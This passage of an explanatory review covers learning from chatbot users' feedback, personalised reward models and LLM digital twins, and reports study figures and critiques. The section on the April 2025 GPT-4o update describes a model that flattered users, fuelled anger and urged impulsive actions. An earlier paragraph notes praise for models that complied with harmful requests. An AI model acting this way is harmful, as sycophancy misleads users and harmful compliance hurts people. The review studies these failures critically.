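| Reading and mouse movement | Lingers on some text and skips the rest | People spend longer on what they like |

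A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one response but doesn't show what the user would have preferred, whereas a user who edits a response writes the preferred version. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods, PRELUDE and CIPHER, that turn a user's edits into a written description of their preferences and add it to later prompts. But people often edit a response after pasting it into a document or an e-mail, where the chatbot's developer can't see the changes. Most studies use follow-up messages instead because they are already in the logs.

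### From a correction to a preference pair

Suppose a user asks for a lasagne recipe for six people, and the chatbot gives quantities for two. The user points this out, and the chatbot sends the recipe again with larger quantities. Researchers can make a preference pair from this exchange, with the original request as the prompt, the second recipe as the preferred response and the first as the rejected one. The label should hold for anyone who makes the same request, because the first recipe didn't do what the user asked.

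Suppose the user asked only for a lasagne recipe, got a good one with beef, and then said it should be vegan. The same procedure would label the vegan recipe as the better response to the original request, although most people who ask for lasagne don't want a vegan one. The second message added a condition, so it isn't evidence that the first response was poor.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a similar example about pasta. They used a language model to pick out which pieces of feedback in real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It selected only 47.9% of them, and a human annotator who checked a sample of its decisions judged 86% correct.

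Researchers could avoid the false label by adding the user's second message to the prompt, because a vegan recipe is the better response for someone who has asked for one. But a model trained on that pair would learn only to follow the latest instruction, and nothing about how to answer the original request.

The revised response may also be no better than the first. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used a reward model to compare responses before and after a user complained, in conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset from the Chatbot Arena website. The reward model scored the later response higher in 58% of cases when its prompt included the complaint, and in 25% when the prompt contained only the original request. Most of these responses came from weak models. In WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, the figure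 with the complaint included was 74%.

### Finding feedback in chat logs

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests later in a conversation. Another 27% were further attempts at a request with some feedback, 5% were further attempts without any, and only 1% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback.

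In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used labelled conversations from the same source, of which 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction. These are shares of conversations, not messages, and Jin and colleagues also counted users who merely clarified a request. How often users seem dissatisfied therefore depends heavily on the definition.

The results also depend on the model used to detect feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 108 conversations by hand and agreed fairly well about which messages contained feedback (kappa 0.70). With their improved prompt, GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correct. Newer models may do better, but a million conversations are too many to check by hand, so the detector's mistakes end up in the training data.

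Even if a developer identified praise correctly, rewarding every praised response would reward some that complied with inappropriate or harmful requests. In both datasets, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read some of these conversations and found users praising the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In the Chatbot Arena data, some users praised a model to encourage it to continue with a harmful task.

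### Training on complaints

Three of these studies trained models on follow-up messages, but they made different training examples from the same kind of conversation.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini's rewrite, based on the complaint | None, because the model only learns to imitate the rewrite |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B's rewrite, based on the complaint | A Llama response that replaces ChatGPT's original |
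| DRIFT | A new response from the policy, based on the complaint | The ChatGPT response that the user complained about |

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps train a model. For comparison, they had GPT-4o mini answer the same requests without seeing the complaint or the original response. They trained two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. Using the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short two-part questions. It lowered scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8.

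They suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. For example, a model trained on the vegan correction might start leaving meat out of recipes that call for it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts and inserted four kinds of error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. Two models tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated feedback that explained how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B corrected 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. Feedback that only indicated that something was wrong, roughly as a thumbs-down does, still helped a little.

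The researchers then looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer in 80.9% of these cases when Qwen wrote the revisions, but only 54.6% when Gemini did. The judge could also call a tie, so it didn't necessarily prefer the wrong answer in the other cases. Still, an evaluation that misses so many corrections would underestimate the value of feedback.

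The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Gemini's revisions addressed the user's complaint 89% of the time when it was given the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. But knowing what the user wants gives a model an obvious advantage on that test, and the result doesn't show that other users would prefer the revision. The automatic check also agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors). The study shows that LLM judges miss some real corrections, but not that this explains the lower WildBench scores.

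Jin and colleagues report larger gains from user feedback, mostly dependent on filtering. They removed low-quality examples and kept a rewrite only if a reward model scored it above the response it replaced. Training on the filtered rewrites raised the model's win rate against ChatGPT's original responses by more than 20 percentage points, as judged by an LLM, compared with 2.5 points without filtering. Much of the improvement did not require the users' feedback. Rewriting responses from scratch without it raised the win rate on an overall measure from 32.5% to 46.3%, and using the feedback raised it to 52.0%.

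Another problem with treating these pairs as users' preferences is that the users were reacting to different text. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama write new replies. A user who complained about ChatGPT's lasagne recipe had never seen the Llama recipe that became the rejected response.

DRIFT uses the response that the user complained about as the rejected one in each training pair. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models on 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied after a revision. They then had the model write new preferred responses, trained it on the pairs and repeated the process with the improved model. The best WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 58.4 for the 14-billion-parameter model. A similar method that used the model's own responses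 as the rejected ones reached at most 48.9 and 56.6, respectively.

Wang and colleagues also tested SPIN, which treats the responses that satisfied users as preferred and the model's own responses as rejected. It lowered the scores to 42.9 and 47.2 after one round and further after the second. They conclude that dissatisfaction is the more useful signal. But DRIFT trained the newer Qwen models away from old ChatGPT responses, while SPIN trained them toward such responses. This difference could have helped DRIFT and hurt SPIN regardless of what users thought of the responses. Using ChatGPT responses that drew no complaint as the rejected ones would help separate the two explanations.

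DRIFT also seems to have made responses longer. In one run, the larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another test with an LLM judge, rose from 36.7% to 48.8%, but only from 43.6% to 45.4% after an adjustment for length.

### UPSHIFT and the average effect of an intervention

UPSHIFT uses a user's follow-up messages to adjust later responses to that user, without training the model. It needs several conversations in which the user asked for changes. For each conversation, Wang and colleagues subtract the model's hidden states for the first response from those for a later one. They average these differences across the user's conversations and add a small multiple of the average to the hidden states when the model answers a new question.

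If a user asked for shorter answers in one conversation about tax and another about gardening, averaging the changes should largely cancel out those specific to each topic and leave a general change toward brevity. If the user wanted shorter answers about tax but longer ones about gardening, averaging could lose both preferences.

The method assumes that users' interventions improve responses on average. If R is the user's satisfaction with a response to the original request, the assumption is

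E[R(response after the feedback) − R(response before it)] > 0

where E is the average over messages that contain feedback. Individual revisions can fail as long as the average improves. But if users often change their goal, a response that suits the new goal may be worse for the original request, and the average could be zero or negative.

The researchers had language models play 40 people based on public LinkedIn profiles, so they didn't test this assumption with real users. Each simulated user held 60 conversations with the chatbot. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged responses on new topics with the same profile as a guide. The best version of UPSHIFT raised the Elo rating, a Bradley–Terry score on a different scale, from 1364 to 1605 for Qwen3 8B. That difference implies that a steered response would beat an ordinary one about 80% of the time.

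Much of this gain may not be specific to the individual user. For five simulated users, Wang and colleagues compared steering based on the user's own conversations with steering based on someone else's. Using the user's own conversations scored 32 to 105 Elo points higher, depending on the model and settings, which implies a win rate of only 55% to 65%. Both kinds of steering may have moved the model toward responses that most of the simulated users, or the judge, preferred.

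### Mouse movements and gaze

Even users who write no follow-up message move the mouse and read at least part of the response. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded this behaviour with the participants' consent. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk chose subjects they wanted to learn about and asked language models at least three questions. The website recorded the mouse position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. In 695 comparisons, the worker saw two responses side by side and said which was better.

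Reward models predicted these choices correctly about 55% of the time from the question and responses alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 53% of the time. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, was right 64% of the time when trained on features such as how long the person spent on each response and how far they read. Its accuracy fell to 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data.

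The 64% accuracy is probably too high because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the comparisons, including those they later tested the model on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%, which is a fairer estimate. Some features also covered the time when the worker was marking a preference, so the mouse position may have partly revealed it.

People tended to prefer the response they spent longer on, which fits the earlier finding that raters more often re-read the response they choose. But people can also spend longer on a response because it is confusing. Mouse movements are better evidence of reading when the response is long, because the reader has to scroll. For short responses, Chang and colleagues found that the position of the mouse was only weakly related to where people were looking.

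This kind of predictor also can't score a response until somebody has read it, so it is much less convenient for training than an ordinary reward model. Chang and colleagues used its predictions to train eight small models on responses that the workers had already read. The version without gaze data raised the models' scores from an LLM judge by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.12 for a text-only predictor. The version with both mouse and gaze data predicted choices more accurately but raised the scores by only 0.19.

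### Who leaves feedback

*DRIFT*, by Wang and colleagues, cites a figure that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback such as thumbs. Those who do often have extreme opinions, so a response can get mostly positive feedback even if it disappoints most users. Suppose 10,000 people see a response that delights 30% of them and mildly disappoints the rest. If 5% of the delighted users click thumbs-up and 1% of the disappointed users click thumbs-down, the developer gets 150 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down, which is 68% approval.

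Follow-up messages are an incomplete record of what users thought of an answer. Users who give up after a bad answer leave no complaint, and those who got what they needed have little reason to write again. The people who complain are those who still think the chatbot can help. Public logs also cover only particular groups of users. WildChat's users received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and many visitors to Chatbot Arena came to test the models rather than to get something done.

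### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a developer relies on feedback of this kind. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

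OpenAI first blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each seemed beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

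According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes made the effect worse. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Its account is good evidence that the thumbs signal contributed, but it doesn't show how much.

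The tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the results were likely to share the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

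OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, gave more weight to testers' impressions and planned an opt-in early trial for users. In its first account, the company had said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubted that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

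Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may like an encouraging response today and regret following it six months later, and the developer has no simple way to connect the regret to the response. Developers could count how often people return to the chatbot, but, as with social media, people may keep returning to something that does them little good. Asking users again after a few weeks would be more direct, though the results would again depend on who chooses to answer.

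### Real tasks and consent

Logs still have an advantage over most rater studies because many of the people in them needed the answer. A programmer can run the code and report the error, while a rater may only judge whether it looks right. Jin and colleagues argue that raters ordinarily judge responses outside any real task, and that the amount of data depends on the budget for raters. Users' complaints also show what was wrong, unlike a choice between two responses.

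The requests in logs may be more varied as well. Jin and colleagues measured the average distance between numerical representations of requests, where a higher value means more variety. The average was 0.865 for WildChat, 0.848 for HelpSteer2 and 0.751 for Anthropic's public comparisons. The small difference between WildChat and HelpSteer2 suggests that a well-designed rater dataset can cover almost as wide a range of requests as logs do. Developers can also take real requests from logs and have raters compare responses to them.

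Using logs raises a question of consent that rater studies mostly avoid. A person who tells a chatbot that its answer is wrong is trying to get a better answer, and may not realise that the message could become training data. Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations can leak private information. Users are even less likely to notice mouse tracking, which needs no special equipment. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without permission.

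Telling users how developers use their feedback would be fairer, but it would also change the feedback. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback if they know that models will learn from it. Some might exaggerate their complaints to influence the model, much as raters could misreport their preferences to change which response wins.

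## Predicting the preferences of particular people and groups

The reward models described so far give a response the same score no matter who reads it. To improve predictions when readers disagree, researchers have given models readers' demographic details, earlier choices, writing samples and answers to long questionnaires. Earlier choices have helped most and demographic details very little.

### Ratings linked to facts about the raters

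To test such predictors, researchers need data that record who made each choice. PRISM links 8,011 conversations with 21 language models to the profiles of 1,500 people from 75 countries. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes the samples from the United Kingdom and the United States as census-representative. Participants held their own conversations, so two people seldom judged the same responses. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference in their ratings comes from the people rather than from the texts and their subjects.

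Meta's Community Alignment dataset makes such comparisons easier. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes its 233,319 comparisons of responses by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and 44% of the judgments include a written explanation.

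The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample in each of the five countries. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each participant 20 of them, each with four responses. One response was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and the third was balanced. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional and religious values against secular ones, and economic and physical security against self-expression.

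A participant's score on each contrast was the average of their choices, with 1 for the secular or self-expressive response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the opposite. In every country, most scores were near the middle, but many people fell into each of the four combinations of values. Someone's country is therefore a weak predictor of which response they will prefer. Some of the spread is probably due to chance, since each score would come from only about seven choices if the prompts were evenly divided between the contrasts.

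The 21 language models the researchers tested varied much less. In English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular and self-expressive values, and only 41% of people scored within the models' range. This limits what preference data can show. If a grieving user would like a response that mentions their faith, but all the candidate responses are secular, the user's choice will show only which secular response they like best.

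Drawing several responses from the same model seldom solved this problem. On average, a set of four contained a response with traditional values for only 15% of prompts. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment.

### Demographic facts, topics and individual tastes

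In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much different facts about a person help predict their choices. They used a part of PRISM that earlier researchers had filtered to keep difficult and highly personal choices.

| Information about the person | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Demographic facts | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| Earlier choices | 56.2% | 57.1% |

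People's earlier choices helped predict their preferences several times as much as demographic facts did, although neither helped much. Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM also suggests that profiles help little. A group's name may be more informative when its members joined for a shared purpose, as with the Reddit communities in *ComPO*.

The topic also matters, because one person may want different things from different conversations. In the same study, OpenAI's o3 predicted each user's choices from a persona, a short description of the user inferred from their earlier choices. It was right 58.5% of the time with one fixed persona per person, and 63.9% when it wrote a new persona for each prompt. The two methods also used different instructions, so the topic may not explain the whole difference.

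These results don't show exactly how much of the variation in people's choices comes from demographics, topic and individual taste. A fact can affect someone's choice even if a model makes poor use of it.

### Three ways to predict for one person

Personalised reward models receive some of the "hidden context" that ordinary reward models lack, in one of three main ways.

| Method | Input about the person | Output |
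|---|---|---|
| Condition on past choices | Earlier prompts, each with the chosen and the rejected response | A score for each new response |
| Adapt some weights | The same earlier comparisons | A slightly changed reward model, which scores the new responses |
| Infer a description | Samples of the person's writing | A description in words, which a language model then follows |

P-GenRM uses the first method but also writes a description of the person. It receives a random selection of the person's earlier comparisons, writes a persona suited to the new prompt, and uses the persona to set weighted criteria for scoring the responses. If someone has often chosen blunt answers, it might give directness a large weight. In training, the researchers rewarded it for picking the response the person had chosen and for using criteria that covered what the person had said they wanted.

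A model given a person's past choices may still ignore which response the person preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in users' histories, so that the histories described people with the opposite tastes. Reward models given the swapped histories still made 86% of their initially correct predictions. The models did use the histories in some way, because including them raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. They may have relied on other clues, such as the user's earlier questions.

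The researchers' alternative, P-TTT, uses the labels to change some of the reward model's weights. Let k be the list of numbers that represents a response inside the network, with k⁺ for a response the person chose and k⁻ for the one they rejected. In the simplified version that the researchers analyse, which has a single layer,

personal score = shared score + c × Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k

where Σ adds up the person's past comparisons, c is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If c is positive, a new response gains points for resembling the responses that the person chose more than the ones they rejected.

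Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for brevity and one for warmth, and a user chose a response with the values (0.9, 0.2) over one with (0.3, 0.2). The difference is (0.6, 0). A new short response with the values (1, 0.5) gains 0.6c, while a long one with (0.2, 0.5) gains only 0.12c. Warmth has no effect because the two earlier responses were equally warm. Real representations are much longer, and their numbers rarely have clear meanings like these.

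Swapping all the labels in this formula reverses the adjustment, so a response that would have gained points loses the same number. In the experiments, the swap changed 78% of P-TTT's initially correct predictions. P-TTT took a little over half as long to score responses as a model that reads the whole history each time.

The third method needs no earlier comparisons. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), a paper from Apple, concerns AI writing assistants that infer a description of a user's preferences and then follow it. According to the paper, existing methods often produce generic descriptions. For example, "likes clear and friendly writing" fits almost everyone, while "starts with the request and never uses exclamation marks" could distinguish one user from another.

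Writing samples are probably a better guide for drafting e-mails in someone's name than for explaining things to them. A lawyer who writes formal letters may still want a chatty explanation of her blood test results.

Inferring broader traits from writing is also difficult. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. Adding the posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and longer samples didn't reliably reduce the errors. The models did best with people near the middle of the scale, where guessing the average is already close. Style may be easier to infer than personality because it is directly visible in a writing sample.

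### Accuracy compared with a shared reward model

Both groups of researchers compared their method with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model shared by all users. The table shows how accurately each model predicted users' choices. The first two rows are for models with 8 billion parameters and the others for models with half a billion.

| Test | Users | Shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
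| PRISM | Real people | 63.3% | P-GenRM, 65.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real people | 67.2% | P-GenRM, 72.7% |
| UF-P-2 | Constructed | 49.9% | P-TTT, 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | Constructed | 58.4% | P-TTT, 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 48.8% | P-TTT, 61.3% |

P-GenRM's accuracy rose to 68.1% on PRISM and 75.9% on Chatbot Arena when it averaged 16 scores for the user with 8 scores based on the preferences of similar users. Three earlier personalised reward models were less accurate than the shared model on both tests, and were right 57% to 58% of the time on PRISM.

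Part of P-GenRM's advantage may come from writing out its criteria before it scores, which the shared model doesn't do. But the user's own history also seems to matter, since accuracy fell to 57.7% on PRISM and 66.9% on Chatbot Arena when the researchers used only the preferences of eight similar users. The filtered data also favour personalised methods, so the gains would probably be smaller for ordinary users and prompts.

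P-TTT's larger gains come from three tests with artificial users. Two of the tests define users by the quality they care about in a response, and the third simulates users with different combinations of existing reward models. In two of the three tests, the shared model does no better than guessing, which leaves much room for improvement. These users also follow their assigned preferences more consistently than a person would. The results are good evidence that P-TTT can learn a preference from past choices, but not that real users' choices show preferences this clearly.

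### Preferences stated in the prompt

If a user states a preference, a reward model doesn't have to infer it. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can follow such statements. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop.

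A reward model succeeds if it gives the highest score to the one response out of four that matches the prompt. The best of 24 reward models succeeded 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that identified the right response for about a third of the prompts and guessed for the rest would also succeed about 49% of the time.

In comparisons between two responses, where guessing would score 50%, the best model was right 69.97% of the time. Choosing among four is harder because the right response must score higher than all three alternatives. If mistakes were independent, a model with 70% accuracy on pairs would get all three comparisons right only 34% of the time. The actual figure is higher because a model that scores the right response above one alternative tends to score it above the others too.

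The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of each prompt with the same meaning and checked whether a model ranked the four responses in the same order each time. The model with the highest accuracy on pairs gave the same order all three times for 58% of the prompts. The model with the highest accuracy on sets of four, a large Qwen model that ranked all the responses at once, did this for only 16%.

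Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and the correct answer is the response that a prompt's writer had in mind. Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the tasks by hand, but real users might sometimes have found a second response equally suitable, so the highest achievable score may be below 100%. Still, a reward model that often misses a preference stated in the prompt is unlikely to do well at inferring an unstated one.

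### Language models that answer in place of people

Digital twins are language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Researchers hope to use them in place of survey respondents, and companies already sell similar services for market research.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that created digital twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered the same questions again later. For instance, if people repeated 80% of their original answers, their twins would have matched 68% of the original answers.

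Peng and colleagues' own results were much less encouraging. They created a digital twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 the person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. The same people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

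| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's usual answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the score for random answers, 0.629. A model given more than 500 answers about a person was only 0.014 more accurate than one given no information about them, and barely more accurate than one given demographic facts.

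### Average accuracy and individual differences

The two studies can both be right, because a twin can give accurate answers without capturing how its person differs from others. Suppose half of a group answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 6. If every twin answers 5, average accuracy is 0.92, but the twins' answers don't show which people chose 6. Correlation across people measures whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers, so it is much more sensitive to individual differences.

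Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who answer 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each wrong by one point, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person gave the higher answer.

The interview study reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across each person's answers to different questions. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that parents should love their children than that taxes should rise, so a twin with no information about a person could reproduce much of the pattern in their answers. Calculating the correlation across people for one question removes this advantage.

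Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that digital twins were 68% to 72% accurate across 17 tasks, depending on the language model. Correlations across each person's answers were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, the correlations across people were no higher than random answers could produce.

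Differences between the interview study and the mega-study could also explain part of the gap. Interviews may reveal more than questionnaires, or the interview transcripts may have covered subjects close to the survey questions. Peng and colleagues couldn't check this because the interview data aren't public. Their own studies included new questions that were unlikely to appear in a language model's training data.

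The twins also differed from each other less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer on average to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people the twins represented. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. Using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't change the overall result, and the best correlation in any version was 0.23.

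Some errors came from giving twins too much knowledge. Zhang and Ma's twins nearly always gave the correct number of African countries in a task where people's guesses normally depend on a number they have just seen. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine because they would rather risk the disease than cause harm by acting. Only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused, depending on the model.

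### Predicting groups instead of individuals

A synthetic sample can be useful if it matches a group, even when its members don't match real individuals. OpinionQA also judges models by how well they match groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested both kinds of match using a workplace survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. They gave language models eleven facts about each of 100 respondents, such as age, job and experience of recent changes at work, and had them answer 68 questions.

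The researchers scored each synthetic sample on how well it reproduced the survey's answer distributions, the connections between questions and the differences between groups. The best of 47 language models scored 0.813 out of 1, slightly below the 0.824 scored by a standard statistical method that used only other respondents' answers. Newer models weren't generally better. The newest release did reliably worse than an earlier one in five of ten product lines and reliably better in none.

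They also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing text. Averaged over respondents, these probabilities were fairly close to the distribution of human answers. But they predicted each person's answers less accurately than a method that used only the frequencies of other respondents' answers. If 30% of the others had chosen "agree", that method would give the person a 30% chance of choosing it.

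Part of the problem was that the facts in the profiles were weak predictors of people's answers. A regression trained on other respondents to predict answers from the same facts improved on the simple frequencies by only 1.0%. Even a much better language model might therefore learn little about these people from their profiles. Demographic facts also have a weak effect on predictions of which response people will choose.

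Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite studies in which fine-tuning a language model on survey data brought its predictions closer to how human groups' answers were distributed. They also describe a model trained on past rounds of the General Social Survey that predicted people's missing answers well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. Training on surveys therefore seems most useful when the new questions resemble the old ones.

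### From survey answers to choices between responses

Predicted survey answers could help a reward model if they indicate what someone will like in a response. To test this, researchers would have to give a reward model a person's predicted answers and check whether it then predicts that person's choices better. The digital twin studies compare predicted survey answers with real ones, so they don't test this.

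The closest evidence is an experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues that used real questionnaire answers. They gave o3 different parts of PRISM participants' profiles and had it predict the participants' choices.

| Information given to o3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None about the person | 62.4% |
| The person's description of themselves | 63.2% |
| Demographic facts | 63.3% |
| How important the person rated values, factuality and other qualities | 63.6% |
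| A persona inferred by the model | 64.0% |
| The person's instructions for how an AI should behave | 64.2% |
| Persona, importance ratings and instructions together | 66.2% |

Each kind of questionnaire answer raised accuracy by less than two points. The differences between the kinds are too small to rank them with confidence, especially since the experiment used only 15% of the data. But it makes sense that instructions for an AI would help most, because they are directly about its responses, while a self-description may be about honesty in business or family life.

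Predicted answers would probably help less than these real ones, since the predictions would add errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show that predicting survey answers helps to predict choices between responses, and it suggests that any benefit from similar questions would be small. Questions about the task itself might do better. For example, a programmer's answer about whether they want comments in their code could predict their choice between two programs better than their answers to many questions about their values.

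### Personalisation that users don't want

A correct prediction about a user can still make a response worse if the prediction is irrelevant to the request. A nurse who once asked for medical examples may not want them in an explanation of mortgages. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged responses that used personal information about them.

The 87 participants extracted profiles and recent requests from their ChatGPT accounts. For each request, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one response with access to relevant memories about the user and one without. The model received one of three instructions: to use memories only when they would clearly improve the answer, to use them where appropriate, or to use them whenever possible.

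| Instruction about memories | Preferred the response with memory | Preferred the response without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for a clear improvement | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Averaged across models, participants had no clear preference for responses with memory under any instruction, and they liked these responses least when the model used memories most readily. The results differed by model. Under the middle instruction, participants preferred the response with memory more often than not for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but chose Gemini's response without memory almost twice as often as the one with it.

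The figures show that adding a lot of personal information is risky, but not how often memory makes an ordinary answer worse, because the researchers selected pairs in which memories made a large difference. Automatic evaluators chose the personalised responses considerably more often than users did, so a developer who relied on these evaluators would overestimate the value of memory.

The researchers then trained a simple model on the participants' judgments. It compared each pair on features such as the relevance of the memories, unjustified assumptions about the user and the quality of the answer. On pairs where participants had strong preferences, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge.

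The study also measured how consistent individual users are. Ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. If every changed answer was a reversal and not a tie, even a predictor that knew a person's tastes perfectly could be right only 68% to 80% of the time on such pairs. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of the errors personalised reward models make may come from people's own inconsistency.

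Language models also apply stored preferences that they can identify as irrelevant. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, gave models requests and several user preferences, some of which didn't suit the situation. A preference for jokes, for example, shouldn't affect a letter of condolence. When the researchers asked only which preferences applied, Gemma 4 31B excluded 99% of the unsuitable ones in one test. When they asked it to write the response, an LLM judge rated how strongly those same preferences appeared at 9.44 out of 10.

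Asking the models to decide before answering reduced the problem but often made their decisions worse. In the most extreme case, Ministral 3 8B, a smaller model, went from correctly excluding 84% of the unsuitable preferences to excluding 19%.

To find out why, the researchers compared the probabilities of the labels "apply" and "suppress" before the model chose one. Telling the model that it would also have to write an answer made "apply" more likely for both suitable and unsuitable preferences. The model could still distinguish the two groups about as well as before, but more of the unsuitable preferences crossed the threshold for "apply". Subtracting a fixed amount from the score for "apply" reduced the number of unsuitable preferences in the responses and kept most of the suitable ones.

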